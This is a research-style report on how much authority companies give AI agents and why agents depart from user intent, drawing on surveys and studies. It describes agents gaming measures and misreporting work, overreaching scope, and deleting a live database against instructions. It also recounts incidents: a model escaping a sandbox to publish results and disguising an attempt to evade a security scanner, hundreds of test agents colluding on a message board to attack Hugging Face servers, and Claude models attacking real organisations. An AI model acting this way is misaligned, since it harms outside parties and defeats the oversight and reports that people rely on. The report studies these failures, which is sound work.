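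Companies, like consumers, give AI less freedom where mistakes would be more serious. The accounting and consulting firm PwC found that only 20% trusted agents with financial transactions. The software review site G2 found in *Bounded Autonomy* that 77% of enterprises used AI only to assist with sensitive work and required human approval.

The surveys differ too much to average, but they allow a rough estimate. Most large companies that use agents probably let them take some minor actions without approval. Perhaps a fifth let them start payments or sign contracts, though a person may still confirm those, and about a tenth give them wide authority across the business.

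### Do companies stop reviewing their agents?

Few companies say they have decided to stop reviewing their agents, but many do so inconsistently. In EY's survey, 62% said capable human judgement covered most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents in real time.

People can also formally approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports that 72% of data executives would approve agents' critical decisions even when they couldn't review the reasoning behind them. Only 11% believed agents were ready to work autonomously in sensitive areas such as hiring and regulatory compliance. A company run this way could truthfully say in a survey of authority that a person approves every critical decision, but that approval would add little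 protection, as with the coding commands in the previous section.

Other companies couldn't review everything their agents do even if they wanted to. Of Illumio's respondents, 84% said they could see how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. In the Palo Alto survey, 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

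The consulting firm Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear rules on which decisions agents can make without human approval. These gaps aren't evidence that organisations trust agents, because a company without such rules hasn't decided how much authority it wants its agents to have.

We also cannot infer what a company wanted from what its agents did. In Cequence's survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, although more than half of those caught the action before it caused damage. EY's figure for agent problems is higher, at 99%, but it includes actions the organisation blocked in time, and EY did not measure how serious the problems were.

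### Will competition force companies to give agents more authority?

Companies that now insist on human approval might not be able to keep doing so. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise. He was responding to the idea of avoiding the dangers of agents by building only tool AIs, which supply information and leave every action to a human. He gives two reasons why this would not last.

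The first is economic. Having a person approve each action adds cost and delay, and as AI systems get faster and more capable, she slows them down more and adds less value. If a supplier cuts its price overnight, an agent with authority to buy can order at once, while a rival's agent has to wait for a manager to arrive in the morning. Over many such decisions, the company that lets its agent act without approval will have lower costs, and its rivals will have to copy it or lose business.

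The second reason is that being able to choose its actions makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to look at, when to run a test, which tools to use and how long to spend on a problem. So even a customer who only wanted advice would get better advice from an agent.

If Gwern is right, spending on agents could predict future autonomy without showing that companies want it. Each company might prefer to keep requiring human approval if its rivals did too, but drop the requirement because it can't rely on them to keep theirs.

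The second reason has held up well. Many current chatbots search the web and run programs before answering, which helps with questions they couldn't answer from memory. But an agent can get much of this benefit without any authority over money or contracts. For example, an agent that can read documents and run calculations in a closed environment chooses its own actions in Gwern's sense, but it can't commit the company to anything.

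The economic argument bears more directly on authority. The rise in large companies scaling agents and Illumio's finding that most respondents have dropped some approvals within a year both fit this argument. It should be especially strong in computer security, where an automated attack can spread faster than a person can approve a response. Yet 70% of Darktrace's respondents said AI could act only with human approval. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), a poll of 100 security chiefs by a company in the field, 84% agreed that agents should do the first examination of alerts, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully.

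Some companies are even slowing down. Sean Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, reports a December 2025 survey of 250 senior security professionals, most of whom were slowing agent projects because of the risks. Apono, the security company that published the findings, has an interest in stressing those risks, and nobody knows how long the caution will last. Still, the survey shows that competition hadn't yet overridden other concerns, even in a field where speed matters a great deal.

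If companies that use agents were already outcompeting others, we might expect to see it in their profits. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, although more organisations were scaling AI. This doesn't refute Gwern, because competition can force companies to pass the gains to customers as lower prices, and a company might have to adopt agents just to keep its current profits.

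The most successful companies offer some support to both sides. In a McKinsey survey, 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. They were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. But they were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output.

EY found a similar pattern in the 6% of organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of these, 64% listed time or cost savings among agents' most valuable outcomes, compared with 39% of the rest. They were also more willing to trust agents with financial transactions without prior approval (54% against 33%). Both comparisons are only correlations, and well-run companies may be better in general. Still, they suggest that good controls can make a company more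 willing to delegate. If so, the companies that benefit most need not be those that gave up oversight first.

Companies also lose ground to competitors when they make mistakes. In G2's survey, 54% of respondents named risk and liability as the biggest constraint on scaling AI. Dropping approvals makes sense only if the time saved outweighs the harm from extra errors, which is plausible for routine stock orders but much less so for regulatory filings.

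Competition pushes companies most strongly to remove delays, which they can do without removing every limit. An agent that may spend up to £500 without asking can place a £200 order just as quickly as one with no limit. An automated check like the one in Claude Code's auto mode also removes most of the delay while still blocking some actions. Competition may therefore eliminate many permission prompts but leave spending limits in place, at least where the limits rarely interfere with profitable work.

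In a global survey of executives by the consultancy BCG, 76% of respondents saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. This doesn't settle how much authority companies will give agents, because companies also set spending limits for human coworkers and seldom let a new employee sign contracts alone.

### Are managers under pressure to deploy agents?

Many executives believe something like the economic argument, whether or not it is right. In a report by the consultancy Capgemini, cited by NDTV, 93% of business leaders thought that organisations that scale agents within a year would gain a critical edge over competitors. In Avanade's survey, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. If enough companies act on this belief, they could end up racing each other even if moving first brings little advantage.

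Managers also face this pressure personally. In a July 2026 survey for Dataiku, which sells AI platforms, the Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers in eight countries. According to the Polish magazine Wprost, 87% said their chief executive had told them their job depended on AI results, and 72% expected cuts to their AI budget if there were no results by the end of 2026. Officers in this position might deploy agents even if they don't think the agents are ready.

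Gravitee found that eight in ten organisations felt pressure to deploy agents even when security was not fully in place. For more than a third, the pressure came from the boardroom. Nearly a third of the technology leaders surveyed were personally uncomfortable with the pace. Companies' spending therefore does not reliably show what their technology leaders want.

The chief executives are demanding results, though. An officer who has to show savings by December could deploy an agent that only drafts replies for staff to approve. The danger is that staff will review fewer drafts, since reviewing takes time and cutting it is the easiest way to increase the savings. Consistent with this concern, 62% of respondents to Illumio's survey agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

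Wprost reports that the pressure on chief information officers is especially strong in the UK, where 53% of them said an agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. That pressure may partly explain the difference, but British companies may also use more agents or be better at noticing when one breaks a rule.

In Avanade's survey, 45% of respondents ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

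### What would show that companies want autonomous agents?

A company's spending is better evidence that it wants autonomous agents when the company says what the money is for. OpenAI, for instance, is openly working towards an automated researcher that would need less human oversight. Most companies want more ordinary things, such as cheaper software or faster customer service, and would probably accept a supervised or unsupervised agent that provided them.

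Changes in permissions would be better evidence than budgets of whether companies are choosing to give agents more authority. If the wholesaler raised its agent's payment limit from £100 to £1,000 after a year of good results, it would be choosing to give the agent more authority, and if it also stopped checking the payments, to supervise it less. Researchers would need to follow the same companies over time and ask whether anyone made the changes deliberately, since an agent can also gain access through neglect.

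Some of the money companies spend on AI goes towards restraining it. In Avanade's survey, 47% of respondents named security, privacy, governance and regulatory compliance as an area of heavy AI investment, more than named any other area.

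## Why do agents do something other than what was meant?

When an agent does something its user didn't want, it is usually still trying to complete the user's task. The user leaves something out of the instruction, the agent guesses what was meant, and nobody checks the guess before the agent acts on it. Agents also break clear instructions, get around obstacles that someone put there on purpose, and claim to have done work they haven't.

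### Lack of skill or departure from intent?

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks skill, as when it tries to repair a program and writes code that crashes. It may also repair the program but delete a folder of old files, which its user did not intend. A more capable model should write code that crashes less often, but it may be just as likely to delete files its user meant to keep.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tried to separate the two. They took programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and removed or obscured several details each task needed. One question, for example, was about "quick" pit stops in motor racing but did not define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human for the missing details.

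Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39% when it had to notice what was missing and ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. Both models could write the queries, so most of the drop came from failing to find out what the user wanted. The drop would be smaller in ordinary work, where a guess is often right, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solve without asking.

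Noticing a gap is also a skill, so the two causes overlap. An agent can also depart from its user's intent without exceeding its authority. Guessing wrong about what counts as quick causes agency loss, as defined in the first section, whereas deleting files it had no permission to touch is an authority violation.

### Instructions that leave things unsaid

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs of 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something the agent did. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those misreadings, the developer's request had left out a detail that mattered. For example, an agent asked for pagination, which splits a long list into pages, plausibly took the request to mean a list that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, but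 the developer wanted separate pages to click through.

More detailed instructions would prevent some of these misreadings, but agents don't always follow the details they get. The most common problem in the logs was that the agent violated an explicit constraint, which happened in 38% of episodes. One developer asked for a small change to let a single database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration of the database. Tang and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of these violations to the agent simply failing to follow instructions. In another 5%, the agent followed its default habits instead of the developer's preference, as when it added checks for rare errors to a script that was supposed to be minimal.

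An AI model assigned these causes, and it agreed with human experts only 72% of the time. The logs also exclude cases where developers fixed the agent's work themselves without saying so.

### A target that stands in for the real aim

People often judge an agent's work by something they can measure. The agent can then satisfy the measure without achieving the aim, which researchers call specification gaming or, especially during training, reward hacking. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports a user's account of a customer support agent judged on how quickly it resolved requests. The agent began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

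*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings that offer this kind of shortcut. In one, a sales agent on the last day of the quarter can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another, an agent must complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of a nonexistent article. Every leading model tested took such shortcuts in most of the settings.

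Training seems to be part of the cause. Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after this training, and gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The rise was much larger in coding settings than in others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Some of the rise may reflect greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

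Most of these models date from 2025, and two of the eight settings are simple multiple-choice questions. More recent results are mixed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely cheated and often won honestly. But a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole didn't predict its behaviour with another, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a new job.

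Better measures can reduce the problem but probably can't remove it. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of gaming in long coding tasks, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no stand-in for a goal is completely safe from gaming. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models gamed tasks much less often when they were told not to use a particular shortcut or were allowed to give up on an impossible task, but they still did it sometimes.

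### Wrong guesses about scope

Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone, so the agent has to infer how far the job extends. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project notes and an old-looking file with the only copy of a company's live passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, including the passwords. It would still have passed a test of whether it completed the task, because it did tidy the folder.

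Qu and colleagues tested four coding agents on 500 harmless requests like this one, with no permission check to stop them. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI went beyond the scope of the request in 5% to 28% of runs, depending on the agent and the model it ran. OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. When both ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% for Claude Code and 1.1% for OpenHands. This behaviour depends heavily on the product, so calling it a flaw in the model would be misleading.

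Stating the scope of a task helps keep agents within it, but it is hard to say how much. In 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph stating what the user had consented to raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0–4% to 16–21%. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for one model shrank from 17 percentage points to under three.

Agents can also mistake a question for a request. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had an AI model play the user from there. In one version, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in six. When the user asked how feasible a feature was, DeepSeek V4 Pro built it and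 answered that it was fully feasible. These counts include trivial edits, such as changes to code comments, and would be lower if they included only changes to how the program works.

### A blocked route and an unapproved substitute

When an agent can't complete a task in the approved way, it may try another way. In one case Anthropic describes from its own work, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. The upload failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. This was a reasonable way to share a file, but it would have made an internal document public. Auto mode's automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

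Lim and Neo tested how models respond to two kinds of obstacle. In one test, the task required changing a file that the system had marked as read-only, and all three models tried to get around the protection in roughly nine out of ten sessions. In the other, the agent's own login failed, but a colleague's login details were in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in only 1% to 6% of sessions, though in some of the remaining sessions they never found the details.

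An agent that gets around a read-only setting may have mistaken the setting for a fault. To test this, Lim and Neo repeated the sessions with a written rule against editing protected files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped getting around the protection, which suggests that they had misunderstood the situation. Kimi K3 still tried to in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it, so misunderstanding can't be the explanation there. Its developer, Moonshot, has reported that Kimi K3 is excessively proactive and suspects that training on long tasks is the reason.

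A judging model gave the lowest possible score for overeagerness to about seven in ten sessions across the three situations, so overreach was far from constant in these tests. However, the judge and the simulated user were both versions of a DeepSeek model, which may have affected the comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Long tasks and sub-agents

A plan can drift because each step builds on the ones before. For example, an agent cleaning up a company's customer list might assume early on that two entries with the same surname and postcode are the same person. It may then merge the entries for hundreds of married couples. No single merge looks like a change of plan, and the plan the user approved didn't say how to handle couples.

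In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude was working in a long-running session when it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on shared machines. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of specialised chips. The automated check stopped the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say what the user had asked for, so the cause is uncertain. Drift is plausible given the length of the session, but Claude may also have guessed wrongly about which processes belonged to its task.

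Long tasks also give an agent more reason to start sub-agents, which are other agents that handle part of the job. It can start more of them than the user wanted or give them more power than they need. For example, a user might let an agent read and send email so that it can arrange a meeting. If the agent passes on all of its access to a sub-agent that only needs to read a calendar to find free dates, the sub-agent can also email the user's clients.

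The third case involves the same error, but with an access role and not necessarily a sub-agent. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated check caught the mismatch. An administrator can also read the bills, so the access would have worked, and the person who asked might never have noticed how much else it allowed. Anthropic doesn't explain Claude's choice. If Claude didn't know that a narrower role existed, lack of skill was part of the problem.

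Anthropic chose these three cases to show its automated check succeeding, so they illustrate how agents go wrong but not how often.

### False reports

Agents sometimes give a false account of what they have done, which makes any other departure from what the user meant harder to catch. A user quoted by Mittal and colleagues discovered that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Another agent claimed it couldn't send email when it was connected to the user's Gmail account.

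Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports of this kind in 23% of the episodes in which developers pushed back. Some are probably mistakes that occurred because the agent lost track of its own work. Others are specification gaming, like the invented summary of the missing article.

A report can also mislead even when every detail is accurate. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified that a file was deliberately protected, but described removing the protection as a routine repair. A user skimming the log would think the agent was fixing a file and miss that it was disabling a safeguard.

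### What do users complain about?

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and coding tools. They used a language model to search for what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. After excluding cases where the agent couldn't do the job, they had 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories in seven groups.

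| Group | Share of reported failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using far more resources than the task warrants (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course or agreed plan (11.5%), making an unexpected plan (1.8%), failing to adapt when circumstances change (0.5%) |
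| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its actions (10.3%), its environment (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Expanding the scope (7.5%), acting without asking (4.2%), bypassing security (1.3%), asking needlessly (1.2%), stepping outside its role (0.8%), delegating too much to sub-agents (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattery or excessive apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) |
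| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Disclosing data it should have kept private |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Meeting the measure but missing the aim |

The most common complaint was about agents that kept running without making progress. One user reported that an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. This wastes time and money, but it is quite different from an agent taking authority nobody gave it.

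The share of complaints about adherence to instructions fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the 18 months, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people give them bigger jobs, which leave more room for waste. This is plausible, but the share could also fall without any improvement. If 30 of 100 complaints are about ignored instructions, and people then post 50 more about cost, the share falls to 20% even though the number of complaints about ignored instructions is the same.

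Tang and colleagues' coding logs offer some independent support. Developers had to push back less often over time, but violated constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems, which seems to conflict with the trend on Reddit. The type of tool may explain part of this. Violated constraints were more common in agents that run from the command line (49% of episodes) than in those built into a code editor (32%), and many of the command-line sessions came from the last few months of the data.

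### Why complaints are not failure rates

In 15.4% of the reported failures, an agent kept running without making progress. The rate across all tasks is unknown, because nobody knows how many tasks these users delegated successfully without posting about them. People are also more likely to post about a failure that is damaging or strange, and can't post about one they haven't noticed. The language model that searched the posts was nearly always right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of them.

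Mittal and colleagues tested how well the Reddit complaints reflect users' experience. They showed 73 experienced users realistic scenarios of failures and asked whether they had experienced each kind. Each person rated five categories, so every category had 14 to 17 ratings. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it. For example, 13 of 16 had used an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, but only 1.3% of the complaints were about this.

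Users' recall was equally unreliable. Before seeing the scenarios, only about half of the users could describe a specific failure, and together they mentioned just 14 of the 23 categories, even though at least one participant had experienced each of them.

The users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they considered most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Bypassing security had the highest average seriousness rating, 4.2 out of 5, and acting without asking was also among the serious failures people thought they would miss. These are opinions about scenarios, and people may judge a failure more serious partly because it is hard to notice. But if they are right about what they would miss, complaints will understate the failures they consider most serious.

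Compared with people who had only imagined a failure, those who had experienced one found it easier to notice and less serious, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that such failures are manageable. But they could only report failures they had caught, so we can learn little from their experience about undetected failures.

### Delegation regret

Users may regret what an agent did even if the result was good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. One task was to write and send an email to a professor, and OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the student first.

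All 20 students described the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. On average, they rated the email's success at 3.70 out of 5 and their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65, far higher than for any other task. One said that OpenClaw "did a good job with the information provided" but thought it risky to let it send an email without a check.

The students' wish for approval averaged only 2.40 for the task with the highest stakes, identifying the right version of an assignment to hand in, so stakes alone don't explain their answers. In that task the agent only told them which file to submit, and they could check before doing anything, whereas they couldn't take back an email once another person had received it. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks also differ in other ways, so the study can't show whether irreversibility or the presence of another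 person mattered more.

The email was also the least successful of the five results, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality. And since the task was to send the email, an agent could cause this kind of "regret" even by following its instructions exactly. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have waited for a review, since there might have been something to add. The student had authorised the action in words but had not wanted to give up the final decision.

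Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them. Nobody needed to approve such a harmless action, and a short notice would probably have been enough.

### How often should an agent ask?

An agent that asks more often will make fewer wrong guesses, but each question interrupts someone. As Pochampally and colleagues note, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued long before current agents that a system should weigh the expected cost of acting against the cost of deferring to its user. In the simplest version, the agent should ask if

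*chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.*

Suppose answering an agent's question would take the user two minutes, and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong if it doesn't ask. If a wrong guess would give a file a bad name that takes a minute to correct, guessing would take up six seconds of the user's time on average, so the agent should go ahead. It should ask if a wrong guess would send a contract to the wrong client and take three hours to sort out, because the average would then be 18 minutes.

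The agent can only estimate these quantities. If it is confident in a false belief, it will put its chance of error near zero and never ask. Trinh and colleagues found this pattern in some models, while other models recognised that they were uncertain and still got the task wrong. The downside of asking isn't fixed either, since people who face many requests give less attention to each one, as the experiments on approvals suggested.

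Trinh and colleagues therefore scored models on how many of the gaps they resolved by asking and how many of their questions were relevant. On the database tasks, some models tended to leave gaps unresolved, while others tended to ask irrelevant questions.

| Model | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% |
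| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% |

The two GPT models rarely asked questions and tended to guess and continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro found many more of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Both faults lower the combined score. An agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, would score under 15%.

It also matters when an agent asks for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) supplied such information to agents at different points in long tasks and measured how much it helped. An answer comes too late if the agent has already acted irreversibly on a wrong assumption. None of the leading models asked at the best time on its own. Some asked too much, in up to 52% of sessions, and others never asked. Claude Code's frequent stops to ask don't show that it asks at the right time.

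An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can send a question, work on other parts of the job, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Asking early delays such an agent less, so it has a reason to ask sooner. But this can make more work for the person answering, especially if several agents share the same person.

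Complaints give a distorted picture of this trade-off too, because people seldom post about minor annoyances. Reddit users reported needless questions less than a third as often as agents acting without asking, but this doesn't necessarily mean that agents should ask more. The 73 users in Mittal and colleagues' study rated needless questions among the least serious failures, so an agent could ask far too many without attracting many complaints, and its users might just turn the questions off.

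It seems possible to train models to judge better when to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions that filled in missing information, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work, so the model had apparently learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

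## What happened when the laboratories' own agents exceeded their authority?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute broke into real companies' systems or tried to trick real people. Most were trying to finish tasks people had given them. Some mistook real targets for part of an exercise, while others recognised that they were exceeding their authority and carried on.

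### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods without help. Staff had it attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. It spent about an hour looking for a way out, found one and published its result on GitHub.

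The two sets of instructions conflicted, so confusion may partly explain this. But a contest's general rules don't override the principal's instructions, and the sandbox was a second sign that the model shouldn't publish. Earlier models also tried to follow the contest's instructions, but gave up when the sandbox stopped them. The new model was more persistent, which made the same misjudgement much more serious.

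OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it. Several later record-breaking entries credit it, including one by an Anthropic model.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the next one and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. This disclosure could only help if someone read the message in time.

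OpenAI caught these problems because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. It suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It had also found that its models tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

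When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low in severity. One missed action was a command to end every program the model had permission to stop on a shared machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems to reflect what happened more than what the model tried to do. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

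### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in early July, when OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each task in this collection requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified weakness in each target and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other.

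ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Agents that were stuck got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

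The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find information about the scorer that would help them game it. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had.

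They also understood that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent reasoned. In the sample of transcripts that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

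Some agents accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its task didn't cover harm to outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the second agent was not its principal and had no authority over Hugging Face. OpenAI trains some models to share work with other agents, and believes the unauthorised messaging came from that training. A company whose agents work in teams faces the same danger if the agents can't tell whose instructions they should follow.

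OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July. The team connected the activity to the intrusion the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

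OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company was already monitoring much of its other work this way, but not these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation with the incident in mind.

METR's account also has limits. OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry, agreed the questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on site. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents' motives are therefore less certain than the broad scale of the attack.

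The agents also planted false outputs in about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But a company that plans to supervise agents by reading their logs afterwards needs those logs to be accurate, regardless of whom an agent is trying to fool.

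### A simulation with a live connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic had asked the models to find a flag by breaking into another machine on a simulated network, but they attacked the wrong targets. The prompt said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The prompt also didn't limit where they could look for the flag.

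Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real.

| Model | What it did | What it did about the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. |
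| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to go further. | Noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation. |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. | Concluded that the target was real and stopped. |

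The research model was the newest, and Anthropic sees this as a hint that more advanced models respond better, but it warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The research model may have responded better because its evidence was clearer.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what people intend. This is fair for the early part of each run, since a model that believes everything it can reach is simulated has reason to think its attacks are harmless. It is much less fair for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it knew that not everything was simulated. Anthropic also has an interest in the distinction, which it uses to contrast its own incidents with OpenAI's. It does accept that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed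 about its surroundings.

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It promised to monitor test records continuously and check outside suppliers more strictly. It also said that a prompt listing the systems in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

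### Did anything similar happen to an ordinary user?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes software from plain-language requests. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

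This agent disobeyed a clear instruction, and it could do so because it had access to the live data. Nobody had asked it to hack anything or switched off its safeguards for a test. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the agent would work on a separate development database, so that its mistakes would no longer reach the live one. He also promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

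### How often does this happen?

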